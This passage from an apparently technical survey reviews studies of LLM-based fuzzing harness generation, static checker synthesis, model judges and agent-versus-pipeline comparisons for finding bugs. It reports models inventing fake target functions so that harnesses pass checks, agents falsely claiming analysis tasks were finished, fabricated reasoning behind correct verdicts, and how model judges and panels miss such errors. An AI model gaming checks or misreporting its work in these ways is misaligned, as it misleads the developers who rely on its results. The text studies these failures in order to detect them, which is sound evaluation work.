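A fuzzer also needs a harness, which turns its random bytes into a call to the function under test. A fuzzing harness runs the code, unlike EVIDENT's harnesses. Pipelines that ask a model to write one usually check that it compiles, calls the target, and runs for 30 to 60 seconds without crashing. They also check that coverage rises, meaning that new inputs reach new parts of the code. They check for early crashes because a crash in the first minute is more likely to come from a bug in the harness than from one in the target.

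This harness can pass all four checks:

```c
int fuzz_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char *copy = copy_bytes(data, size);
    struct message *m = parse_message(copy, size);
    if (m != NULL)
        free_message(m);    /* this also frees copy */
    free(copy);             /* wrong if parsing succeeded */
    return 0;
}
```

Suppose that `parse_message` takes ownership of the copy when it succeeds and leaves the caller to free it when it fails. Random bytes rarely form a valid message, so the parser rejects every input in the first minute. Coverage still rises, because different malformed inputs fail at different points. After half an hour, the fuzzer finds a valid message, the harness frees the same memory twice, and the program crashes. A program that uses the library correctly could never cause this crash, even though it looks like a bug in the parser.

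*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bad harnesses pass the usual checks. In a test on 85 C functions, some models wrote a fake version of the target function when they couldn't work out how to use the real one. The fake compiles and the harness calls it, but the fuzzer then tests code the model invented. When the models had little information about the project, 61 of DeepSeek V3.2's harnesses passed the checks, and 24 of those contained a fake. For GPT-5 mini, 10 of the 56 that passed contained one. Providing examples of how other code calls the target eliminated the fakes from Claude Haiku 4.5's harnesses, but 23 of DeepSeek's 70 still contained one.

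A parser can easily find these fakes by checking whether the harness defines a function with the target's name. When the researchers added this check, GPT-5 mini produced 49 real harnesses instead of 46, because each rejection led to another attempt. As described, the check looks only for the target's name, so it would miss an invented helper function with a different name.

Their improved system, HarnessAgent, includes this check and lets the model look up definitions and examples. It produced an accepted harness within three attempts for 88 per cent of 65 C functions and 81 per cent of 178 C++ functions. In an hour of fuzzing, 75 per cent of the harnesses reached the target function and increased its coverage, but 12.5 per cent never reached it. The usual coverage check can miss this failure because the harness's set-up code also adds to total coverage. Counting only the coverage inside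 the target, as the researchers did in this evaluation, would expose it.

Fuzzing 1,854 functions in 11 widely used libraries with HarnessAgent turned up 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, so about a quarter of the crashes were real. In the packet-capture library libpcap, all nine crashes were false. The harnesses had called functions before the library was in the required state, freed memory that the library still owned, failed to release memory, or passed invalid arguments such as a wrong buffer size. Before reporting a crash, a pipeline could try to reproduce it through one of the library's public functions. If that fails, the crash could still be real, but there is good reason to rank the report lower.

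False crashes at least get noticed. If the 12.5 per cent rate also held for the 11 libraries, about 230 of the harnesses never reached their target functions, and those functions would appear to have survived an hour of fuzzing even though they were never tested.

### Static checkers tested on one patch

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn past patches into static checkers. These checkers are unusually easy to test, because a checker counts as valid if it warns about the code before the patch and not about the code after it. One patch fixed a driver that called `devm_kzalloc`, a Linux function that reserves memory and returns a null pointer if it fails. The driver used the pointer without checking it, and the patch added the missing check. From this patch, the model wrote a checker that tracks every pointer returned by `devm_kzalloc`, marks it as safe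 once the code has compared it with null, and warns if the code uses it before then. The checker found three new bugs in the kernel. A model would have had to read more than 7,000 calls in 5,400 files to do the same search directly.

Testing a checker on the code before and after a patch rules out a checker that never warns and one that always does. It can't show that the checker has captured the general rule, because both versions come from the same place in the code. A checker that recognises `if (!ptr)` but not the equivalent `if (ptr == NULL)` would pass if the patch used the first form, but would raise a false alarm wherever a developer had used the second. A checker that works only when the pointer is stored in a particular kind of structure would also pass, and would miss the same mistake everywhere else.

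KNighter therefore runs each valid checker on the whole kernel, has a model pick out false alarms and revises the checker to avoid them. It produced 37 checkers from 61 patches, counting only those the researchers considered good enough to use. About 35 per cent of the checkers' warnings were still false alarms. The checkers also found 92 previously unknown bugs, which had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average, and developers confirmed 77 of them.

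Neither step measures how many bugs a checker misses, since the only known bug in the test is the one the model worked from. This could explain why KNighter's checkers did so badly in Li and colleagues' later rerun. A better test is possible for some patterns. Linux developers had fixed the `devm_kzalloc` mistake at least six times, so a pipeline could build the checker from one of those patches and count how many of the other five bugs it finds.

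## When the model trusts the tool, or another model does the checking

Suppose one bounded call returns the result that `slot_ok` accepts only 0 to 15, and the pipeline adds that range to the prompt of a later call about the write to `items[n]`. If the range is wrong, the later model starts from a false guarantee. A check on its answer may miss the error, especially if the checker is another model given the same guarantee.

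### False notes about real code

Liu and Gao measured the effect of such notes in *Trusting the Tool*. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and the developers' fixed version. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese vendors labeled functions as safe or vulnerable in 16,572 audits.

For the study, the researchers wrote an analyser that produces notes on risky operations, such as array accesses and divisions. Each note lists the conditions that hold whenever the program reaches the operation, and anything the function fails to guarantee. One function in the media framework GPAC checked only the upper limit of an index called `pps_id`, the same mistake as in the faulty `slot_ok`. The fix added a check of the lower limit.

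The researchers varied only the notes that came with a function:

1. No notes.
2. All the true notes.
3. True notes about the operations that the fix affected.
4. True notes about other operations.
5. A false assurance, given with a vulnerable version, that the missing check was present.
6. A false alarm, given with a fixed version, that an existing check was missing or gave no protection.

For the GPAC function, the false assurance was a note that line 12 checks that `pps_id` is at least 0. Line 12 contained only `return -1;`, so a model could have refuted the note by reading the function.

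Any note draws attention to an operation, whether or not the note is true. To separate the two effects, Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same function. The four configurations they tried first gave these results:

| Model | Vulnerable versions detected: true notes → false assurance | Fixed versions cleared: true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
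| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The deepseek-v4-pro row covers fewer than 30 functions in each column. False assurances significantly reduced detection of real bugs for four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and for two they raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Showing all the true notes improved accuracy by about 2 points over showing none, with a confidence interval from −3 to +7.

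Accuracy can hide a model's trust in the notes. With true notes, qwen-plus labelled 77 per cent of functions vulnerable, so a false alarm had little room to add to that. The researchers therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable versions
- alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on fixed versions
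- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The asymmetry is zero if models follow false assurances and false alarms equally. The researchers defined this measure after seeing the first four configurations, then fixed the hypothesis and analysis before running the other seven. Across those seven, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was 0.16 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Its size still depends on how strongly a model favours one verdict, and kimi-k2.6, which labelled most functions vulnerable, responded to neither kind of note.

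### The models could read the code but often did not look

A preliminary experiment suggested that the errors did not come from misreading the code. The model deepseek-chat worked out the output of short Python programs step by step, and the researchers extracted 1,257 factual claims from its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. The few mistakes were about values in a particular run, such as how many times a loop ran.

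The model made no errors in 337 claims, but the true error rate could still be almost 1 per cent. The programs were also easy, since the model predicted at least 98 per cent of the outputs correctly. On the harder task of listing which functions call which, the best model in Li and colleagues' benchmark missed nearly one call in five. In a small trial on 30 of the C and C++ pairs, though, the model's statements about individual lines were also almost always right, and most of its mistakes were overlooked operations and poor judgements.

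In the main study, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances. When asked in a separate call to verify each claim against the code, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances. The model could therefore recognise most false assurances, but it often accepted them during an audit. Part of the gap may arise because finding a check is easier than establishing that none exists. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of note, the model refuted every false alarm for 48 functions and every false assurance for only 36.

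### Which remedies worked

Presenting each assurance in the prompt as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection of bugs under false assurances from 64 to 82 per cent on the original functions. On 192 new pairs, detection rose only from 38 to 45 per cent, which could easily be chance. The first result probably overestimated the effect, because the researchers had chosen this wording as the best of four on those same functions. Printing the cited source line beside each note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the false note.

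A separate verification call worked better. It classified each note as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and the audit prompt then listed the refuted notes as contradicted by the code. Liu and Gao chose this method using a development set of functions and tested it once on 300 unseen pairs. When the notes gave false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54 to 66 per cent, and it did not fall when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's rate with false assurances rose from 78 to 84 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the development set, removing the refuted notes without mentioning them helped only about half as much as listing them as contradicted.

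A pipeline should therefore verify a guarantee before passing it to another call, using ordinary code where possible. For the GPAC function, a parser could establish that line 12 contains no comparison. If only a model can check the guarantee, it should do so in a separate call, which adds cost, and the pipeline should mark any guarantee it could not confirm. That call should not delete warnings, because deepseek-chat also refuted 45 per cent of the true notes about missing guarantees. BugLens and Codex missed real kernel bugs through similar behaviour.

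The evidence is limited because the study tested models only on single functions, mostly under 150 lines, without their callers. It included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and only two configurations used reasoning, both at a low setting. Real analysers also make subtler mistakes than citing a line that contains no check, so their false guarantees may be harder for a model to refute.

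### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Using a model to judge another model's explanation has a related weakness. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example that, with different names, looks roughly like this:

```c
void drop_item(struct store *s, int key) {
    struct item *it = find_item(s, key);
    if (it == NULL) return;
    detach(s, key);                     /* removes the item */
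    it->users = it->users - 1;
    if (it->users == 0) {
        free(it);
        write_log("dropped", it->name); /* it is already freed */
    }
}
```

The function uses memory after freeing it, in the call to `write_log`. A model correctly reported a use-after-free bug but placed it at the first use of `it->users`. It relied on the outdated comment and treated `detach` as freeing `it`, but `detach` only removes the key from an index. A second model, acting as judge, accepted the explanation because it relied on the same comment. A developer who followed the explanation would change the wrong line.

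*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that models such as GPT-4 often gave incorrect reasons for correct verdicts. To see whether newer models do the same, Hu and colleagues had two security experts read explanations from four of them for 64 pairs of functions. Between 19 and 34 per cent of the answers relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code shown. Claude Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as past vulnerabilities, in 44 per cent of its answers, and 61 per cent of those claims were wrong.

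According to the paper's summary, about 60 per cent of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The detailed figures, which combine correct and incorrect verdicts, could support that only for Sonnet 5, and only if its fabricated and unverifiable claims almost never occurred in the same answer. For the other three models, the figures suggest 20 to 30 per cent.

Hu and colleagues' system, VERA, makes the model write its reasoning as a structured record. The record lists the relevant pointers and operations, traces each state change (such as from allocated to freed) along each path, and gives a finding for each type of bug and a final verdict. VERA then checks the record in eight stages, mostly with ordinary code. For `drop_item`, it would find that the record omits the real call to `free` and includes one that the code doesn't contain.

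To test the stages, the researchers planted errors in records that Sonnet 5 had written, for example by deleting a step or reversing a verdict. The ranges below cover five types of memory and resource bug:

| What the stage checks | Who checks | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every path in the trace appears in the list of paths | Code | 100% |
| Each change of state matches an operation, in the right order | Code | 100% |
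| The verdict agrees with the findings | Mostly code | 100% |
| No step relies on code that can never run | Code | 44–91% |
| The trace leaves out no listed operation | Code | 59–71% |
| The record lists the right variables and operations | Code | 53–68% |
| No claim relies on an outside assumption | GPT-4.1 | 20–47% |
| Pointers to the same memory change state together | GPT-4.1 | 17–33% |

When GPT-4.1 did all the checking, it caught at most half of the planted errors in changes of state. Mistral Large did much better, catching at least 94 per cent of the errors in two stages where VERA's code caught 53 to 71 per cent, with a reported false-flag rate of 2 per cent or less. Hu and colleagues attribute its high scores to flagging too much. They may be right, since their scoring ignored errors already present in a record, but the published rates for these two stages don't show it.

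They also report that a model judge missed about 87 per cent of the flawed cases VERA exposed. This comparison used VERA's findings as the standard. The judge read free-form explanations while VERA read structured records, so some explanations may not have contained the error VERA found in the corresponding record.

#### A flawed explanation does not mean a wrong verdict

VERA found errors about equally often in records with right and wrong verdicts. Its state check flagged 39 per cent of both groups, and its verdict check flagged 64 per cent of the records with right verdicts and 59 per cent of those with wrong ones. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models are often right for the wrong reasons. The flags are therefore also almost useless for filtering verdicts. If half of the verdicts were wrong and a pipeline rejected every record that failed the verdict check, about 53 per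 cent of the remaining verdicts would be wrong.

All six models in the main experiment also wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, out of 1,468 functions that every model judged. VERA found a reasoning error in 98 per cent of these cases, but it finds errors in most records, so this isn't evidence that it can pick out false alarms. VERA is more useful for deciding whether a developer can rely on an explanation when writing a patch. It identifies the claim that fails, so the developer can look at the line it refers to.

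### When an agent declares an analysis finished

An agent asked to run an analysis tool on a project may stop once `klee --version` works, before KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, has analysed anything. It may also run the tool only on a toy example, or build the project and never start the analysis. Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) measured how often agents claim success in such cases in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*. They gave four agents 35 tasks, each requiring them to install one of seven tools and run it on a real C, C++ or Java project.

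The researchers first built a working setup for every task by hand. When an agent finished, they reran its setup and compared the output with that of their own. They looked for the expected files, references to the project's own code, and signs of real analysis, such as explored paths or a call graph. Mini-SWE-Agent, a general coding agent, reported success on every task with three of the four models they tried. Manual verification confirmed success on 9, 20 and 57 per cent of the tasks for those three models.

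AnalysisAgent adds a completion check. When the agent declares the task finished, code collects a summary of its commands, the recent output and the locations of the output files. A separate call to the same model acts as judge. It sees this evidence and an example of the tool's normal output, which a model prepared from the documentation, but not the agent's reasoning. If the judge rejects the claim, the agent receives the reason and continues. With Gemini 3 Flash, manual verification confirmed 33 of the 35 tasks.

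The researchers then changed the judge while keeping DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model:

| Judge | Tasks claimed as complete | Tasks confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, separate call | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 28 |
| None | 27 | 24 |

Bouzenia and colleagues conclude that the judge helps, and that separate evidence matters more than a different model, but their table is weak support for this. A judge can only reject claims of success, so removing it should not reduce the number of claims, yet that number fell from 34 to 27. Since each version ran only once, chance may explain much of the difference, including the three-task gap between the two judges. Each version also made three false claims, so the results don't show that the judge reduced them. The manual check is stronger evidence, and parts of it, such as looking for output files that mention the project's own code,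 need no model.

### When a second model repeats the error

Models often fail on the same code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then combined several solutions to each problem by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30 per cent of that expected. Even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

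Voting can still be worthwhile. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers had independently written the same missile-defence program. They used coding agents to produce 48 versions in three programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, groups of three versions that voted failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single versions.

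Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), two Qwen models and one Gemma model accepted 45, 26 and 60 per cent of a set of wrong programs. A pipeline that required all three to approve would have let through 16 per cent of the wrong programs, compared with about 7 per cent if the models' errors were independent. These were small models, so current ones would probably accept fewer, but the overlap may remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer agree more often when both are wrong, which is a reason to choose judges from different developers.

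A standard formula shows how quickly overlap reduces the value of a panel. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. Those judges worked on a language task, so the correlation may differ for code.

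### When a second model adds information

A different model can find errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language items, ten of which were Python modules and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the items, together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

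Part of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing in a new session. On the Python modules, though, Claude's reviews scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. The scoring program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error, and Song did not check its matches by hand.

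Current models can be good at catching errors in short code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve models reviewed correct and faulty modules written in Verilog, a hardware design language. All but one missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty modules. But they rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones, so a team would have to measure wrongful rejections before choosing a model as a check.

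The question can matter as much as the choice of model. In Liu and Gao's study, deepseek-chat refuted most false assurances when its only task was to compare each claim with the code, although it had accepted many of them when judging whole functions. The second check added information even with the same model because the question was easier and required it to check particular lines.

A second model asked whether the explanation for `drop_item` is sound would see the same misleading comment. A better call would supply the body of `detach`, with the comments removed, and ask only whether the function frees the item. If the model answers yes, it should have to name the line, and a parser can confirm that the line contains a call that frees memory. If the source of `detach` is missing, the second model has no new evidence, so its agreement should not count as confirmation.

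## Comparison with agents and with asking for the whole artifact

A prompt for a finished bug report takes minutes to write, and a general coding agent can start on a repository the same day. A pipeline needs parsers, checks and defaults that somebody has to maintain. It is worth building only if it finds more bugs, wastes less of its users' time or costs less to run, and the gain justifies that work.

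### What a fair comparison needs

In a comparison between a pipeline and an agent, both should use the same model, as EVIDENT and Codex did on the kernel warnings, and have the same budget of time, tokens and attempts. An equal time limit can still favour a pipeline that finishes in 30 seconds over an agent that needs ten minutes. The comparison should count both missed bugs and false alarms. The list of known bugs has to come from a source other than the systems being compared, because a system can't miss a bug on a list of its own findings.

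Even an independent list needs a strict rule for matching reports to bugs. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVul*, give an example from a news-reading program that looks roughly like this:

```c
struct data *d = ctx->data;         /* may be NULL */
messages = allocate(length, 1);     /* NULL if length is 0 */
...
print(messages[idx], d->group);     /* uses both pointers */
```

The known vulnerability is that `messages` is a null pointer when `length` is 0. A tool might instead report that `d` could be null, and most scoring rules would count this as a detection because it names the same function, line and type of bug. Sun and colleagues described each of 1,000 vulnerabilities by the statements and conditions that trigger it, and found that matching reports against these descriptions made the scoring about 30 per cent more accurate. Loose matching does more harm with a model, which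 can report anything that looks plausible, than with a conventional analyser, which reports only what its rules find.

### Recovering a security design from code

*A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared a partly fixed pipeline with a one-shot request. A security pattern is a standard design for a protection such as a password login, and it consists of roles that interact in a set order. In a small web application, `login` might receive the request and call `authenticate`, which fetches the user's record with `get_user` and compares passwords with a library's `verify`. The task is to find which roles exist, which code plays each role, and in what order they call one another.

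In their system, SecPatRec, a model first searches the repository for the code that plays each role. It chooses its own searches, so this step is an agent. Ordinary code then follows the calls between those places through a graph of the program. The one-shot version gives the same model the whole codebase and asks for all three answers. The test had 100 cases from 93 Java and Python repositories, and 16 of them exceeded the one-shot version's limit of 900,000 tokens. On the 84 cases that both versions could handle, the scores were as follows, with the one-shot version first:

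| | GPT-6.1 | DeepSeek | GLM | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which roles exist | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Where they are | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.84 |
| How they interact | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.65 |

The interaction score is the product of two fractions. The first is the number of interactions in both the answer and the reference, divided by the number in either. The second is the fraction of pairs of these shared interactions that the answer puts in the right order. An answer with all three reference interactions, one extra interaction and one pair in the wrong order would score 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5.

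SecPatRec's lead on interactions is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers made the reference by running SecPatRec's own graph-following code on the draft roles and having two engineers correct the result, so any mistake the engineers missed counts in SecPatRec's favour. SecPatRec also produced a perfect sequence in 73 of the 80 runs in which it had located every role exactly, but this is weak evidence too, because the same code will usually reproduce its own draft when given the right roles.

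The role labels are also uncertain. Claude Code drafted them, and when the two engineers independently reviewed 114 of the 500, their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then resolved their disagreements and labelled the rest together. Each configuration ran only once. Removing one of the agent's two search tools changed the interaction score by −0.04 to +0.09, depending on the model, so the gaps of 0.03 to 0.07 for three of the models could be due to chance. The paper does not explain why the one-shot version's interaction score was 0.61 with all four models when its other scores varied.

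The difference in token use is clearer. When a codebase was ten times larger, the one-shot version used 7 to 10 times as many tokens and SecPatRec only 1.2 to 1.9 times as many. SecPatRec used fewer tokens than the one-shot version once the codebase exceeded a threshold of 9,000 to 36,000 tokens, depending on the model. At a million tokens, it used between a sixth and a sixtieth as many. An agent working alone would probably save many of these tokens too, since the saving comes from searching the code instead of reading all of it.

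### Finding agents that never stop

IAL-Scan, the system in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looks for programs that can keep calling a model forever. In one real case, a planner calls a model for a plan, tries to parse the reply and calls again if parsing fails, with no limit on attempts. IAL-Scan's code builds a graph of a program's loops, model calls, tool calls and stored messages. It searches the graph for cycles that repeat a costly action, then checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. A rule such as "stop when the model requests no more tools" doesn't count as a limit, because the model may keep requesting them forever.

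On 6,549 repositories, this analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 reviewed them and kept 74, of which people confirmed 68. The researchers then ran Codex and a plain model on the same 264 projects, also with GPT-5.5 and with a limit of 180 seconds per project:

| | IAL-Scan | Codex | Plain model, file by file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 74 | 140 | 183 |
| Of the 68 confirmed failures, found | 68 | 50 | 23 |
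| Projects that hit a time or error limit | 0 | 75 | 1 |
| Tokens per project | 4,200 | 141,900 | 18,100 |
| Seconds per project | 31 | 116 | 34 |

IAL-Scan's perfect score is automatic, because the 68 failures are its own confirmed findings. The researchers partly corrected for this by reviewing the other systems' extra alerts, and found 7 real failures that IAL-Scan had missed. Of the resulting 75 known failures, IAL-Scan found 91 per cent and Codex at most 76 per cent. The choice of projects also favours IAL-Scan, because its own analysis had found a candidate in each of the 264. The other systems had no chance to find failures in the remaining 6,285 projects. GPT-5.5 dismissed 266 candidates, which the paper counts as false alarms without describing any manual review of them.

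Codex ran out of time or failed in more than a quarter of the projects, and might have found more with more time. The plain model read at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file, so it read only about a quarter of the Python files in full. IAL-Scan's result also varies between runs; its model-based filter kept fewer of the 68 in both reruns.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the difference in false alarms. Codex raised between 83 and 90, and IAL-Scan raised 6. More time would not have removed alerts that Codex had already raised, although it might have let Codex check them more carefully. Much of IAL-Scan's precision comes from hand-written descriptions of how eight agent frameworks behave. Without them, it raised 276 alerts and found only 61 of the 68 failures.

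### Writing a harness in four stages or one

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking More, Harnessing Better*, ran the cleanest of these comparisons, because they changed only how their own system asked for the result. The system, SynapseFlow, writes fuzzing harnesses for C programs. It first groups functions that pass data structures to one another. In an image library, for example, one function loads an image from memory, others extract a frame and its pixels, and a last one frees the image. The model then works in four stages:

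1. It writes a short description of each function.
2. It writes a code fragment for each step in the data's path, such as getting a frame from an image.
3. It joins the fragments into one program.
4. It turns that program into a harness and removes anything that would slow down fuzzing.

Code checks the result of each stage for problems such as calls to functions that don't exist. The final harness must also compile and run for 30 seconds without crashing. If it fails, SynapseFlow repeats the last stage, and after several failures it goes back one stage further. Producing a valid harness took an average of 7.8 stage runs, and the minimum possible is 4.

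The researchers then merged the four stages into one prompt and allowed up to ten retries per target. They kept the same model, Qwen3-32B, and the same groups of functions. On 25 C projects, the harnesses from the single prompt reached 47 per cent fewer branches on average, and at least 37 per cent fewer on every project. The experiment does not separate the effect of smaller questions from that of the checks between stages, and the paper gives no token count for the single-prompt version.

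Splitting the task into stages works better when each stage is checked. Suppose each of four stages succeeds with probability 0.8, and a single request for the whole harness succeeds as often as all four stages in a row, which is 0.8⁴ or about 41 per cent. One retry raises the single request's success rate to 65 per cent, while one retry per stage raises the staged version's to (1 − 0.2²)⁴, or 85 per cent. The staged version also does less work, because a failure means repeating one stage instead of the whole harness. Both advantages depend on a check that detects which stage failed. If the errors come to light only at the end, the choice of which stage to repeat is a guess.

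The ultimate aim of fuzzing is to find bugs, and the results on bugs are less decisive than those on coverage. SynapseFlow's harnesses produced 40 distinct crashes, and the researchers counted 31 as genuine bugs. However, 24 of those were in functions that the projects had deprecated or marked as unsafe unless the caller checks the inputs. The other 7 were ordinary bugs, and developers have confirmed 5. Three earlier tools found no ordinary bugs, but they also choose functions differently, so the staging may not explain the difference.

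### Buttercup and RoboDuck

The AI Cyber Challenge looks like a natural experiment, because two teams with opposite designs finished close together. Trail of Bits' Buttercup broke the work into fixed workflows and used models only where conventional tools fell short. The team deliberately avoided expensive reasoning models. Theori's RoboDuck gave its agents as much freedom as possible. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the whole competition, give these results:

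| | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the accuracy penalty | 220.0 | 227.0 |
| Accuracy penalty | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Final score | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Correct patches | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |

The two systems produced almost the same number of correct patches, but RoboDuck submitted more than twice as many patches in total. Most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, and a stricter submission rule could have prevented many of them without any change to the agents. Its higher error rate may therefore be partly due to its submission rule rather than to using agents instead of a workflow.

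Buttercup's score stopped rising after the third of the contest's seven phases, and RoboDuck's after the fourth. The most likely cause is that compiled test programs for the network analyser Wireshark filled about a terabyte of disk space. RoboDuck may also have failed to clean up after earlier tasks. The final scores therefore depend partly on how long each system kept running, which has little to do with who chose the steps of the analysis. The teams also used different models and spent different amounts.

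The winner, Atlantis, combined both designs and scored 392.8. It ran several independent bug finders, including conventional fuzzers, and eight patching agents. Some of the patching agents followed fixed workflows, some chose their own steps, and some were ready-made coding agents. Atlantis stopped at the first patch that passed its validation. Much of its lead came from the later phases, when other systems had stopped or were struggling, so its win doesn't prove that mixing designs is better.

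Zhang and colleagues also tested simple methods in the laboratory. Ordinary parallel fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, and two basic patching agents each fixed about half of them when given the crash inputs. The researchers concluded that a system combining such methods with reliable infrastructure would have finished in the top three. For most teams, reliability mattered more than whether they used workflows or agents.

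### The case against fixed pipelines

A fixed pipeline can handle only what its authors expected. In Java programs that use the Spring framework, a developer can protect a function by writing `@PreAuthorize` above it, and Spring runs the permission check when the program runs. No call in the source code connects the login check to the permission check, so SecPatRec's graph has no path between them. With three of the four models, the one-shot version scored higher than the pipeline on interactions for this pattern in Java, for example 0.35 against 0.16 with GLM. Nguyen and colleagues say the models invented the order of the interactions from their knowledge of Spring. The one-shot answers matched the reference more closely, but an auditor could not confirm them from the code.

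Adding the missing knowledge by hand takes work. SecPatRec uses handwritten rules for seven kinds of missing link. An earlier version guessed links from matching function names, and five of the six interactions it recovered in one codebase were wrong.

The competition produced similar surprises. One project used an unusual fuzzing framework that the systems were not prepared for. Another contained five memory errors in one function, which several systems merged into one because their duplicate filters were too coarse. An agent that can read error messages and change its commands might recover from such problems, but no team had tried using a model this way. RoboDuck's agents did not protect it from a full disk because they worked inside infrastructure as rigid as the other teams'.

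Li and colleagues' memory-leak test also provides direct evidence that agents can find more than fixed systems. The two general agents found most of the leaks even without a list of the functions that allocate memory, while CodeQL and RepoAudit found almost none. The agents could work out a project's own conventions, but the fixed systems had no step for doing this.

#### The cost of building one

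SynapseFlow has about 4,700 lines of code and 139 prompt templates, and works only on C. The competition systems were much larger. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven in *OSS-CRS* and found that every team had built its own version of the same services, such as tracking model spending and rebuilding programs to test patches. Atlantis needs more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. More than half a year after the teams published their code, the systems were still largely unusable by anyone else.

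Agents require some of this work too. An agent needs a spending limit and a safe place to run code, and RoboDuck's team had to build services for both. Pipelines are also becoming easier to write, because models can write much of the code. The fourth-placed team, Fuzzing Brain, had AI generate more than 90 per cent of its system.

#### Whether better models make pipelines unnecessary

In the four-stage calculation, the advantage of retrying each stage separately can shrink as single requests become more reliable. If a single request succeeded 95 per cent of the time instead of 41, one retry would raise that to 99.8 per cent. Four equally reliable stages with the same combined success rate of 95 per cent would reach 99.9 with one retry each. The gap would fall from about 20 percentage points to 0.2, which is too small for most teams to justify maintaining 139 prompts.

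Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. They point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an evaluation of patches by coding agents, both from early 2026, which showed striking results in finding and repairing bugs. They also warn that models working alone still invent facts and give different answers on different runs. Limiting what a strong model sees can hurt its performance, however. In the security-pattern test, GPT-6.1 was the best of the four models at naming roles from a single request but the worst inside SecPatRec, where it often reported roles as missing when a library supplied them.

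SynapseFlow's results don't show whether a single prompt would catch up with the staged design if both used a stronger model. With the strongest model tested, SynapseFlow covered 12 and 24 per cent more branches on two libraries than it did with Qwen3-32B, but on two network programs the model made no difference. The researchers take this as a sign that the staged design depends little on the model, but they did not run the single prompt with the stronger models. A useful test would be to run both designs on each new generation of models and track the gap between them.

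A better model may make some steps unnecessary, but its findings would still need confirmation. However a model finds a memory error, it can supply an input that crashes the program, which anyone can run to check the claim without trusting the model. The finalists in the competition found 25 previously unknown flaws in real projects, and the organisers passed the crash inputs to the maintainers. By contrast, the curl project closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings, according to Chin and colleagues.

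A claim that code is safe has no such simple test, so a pipeline that dismisses warnings will need a proof or a human reviewer as long as the model makes mistakes that matter.

### Letting an agent explore and a check decide

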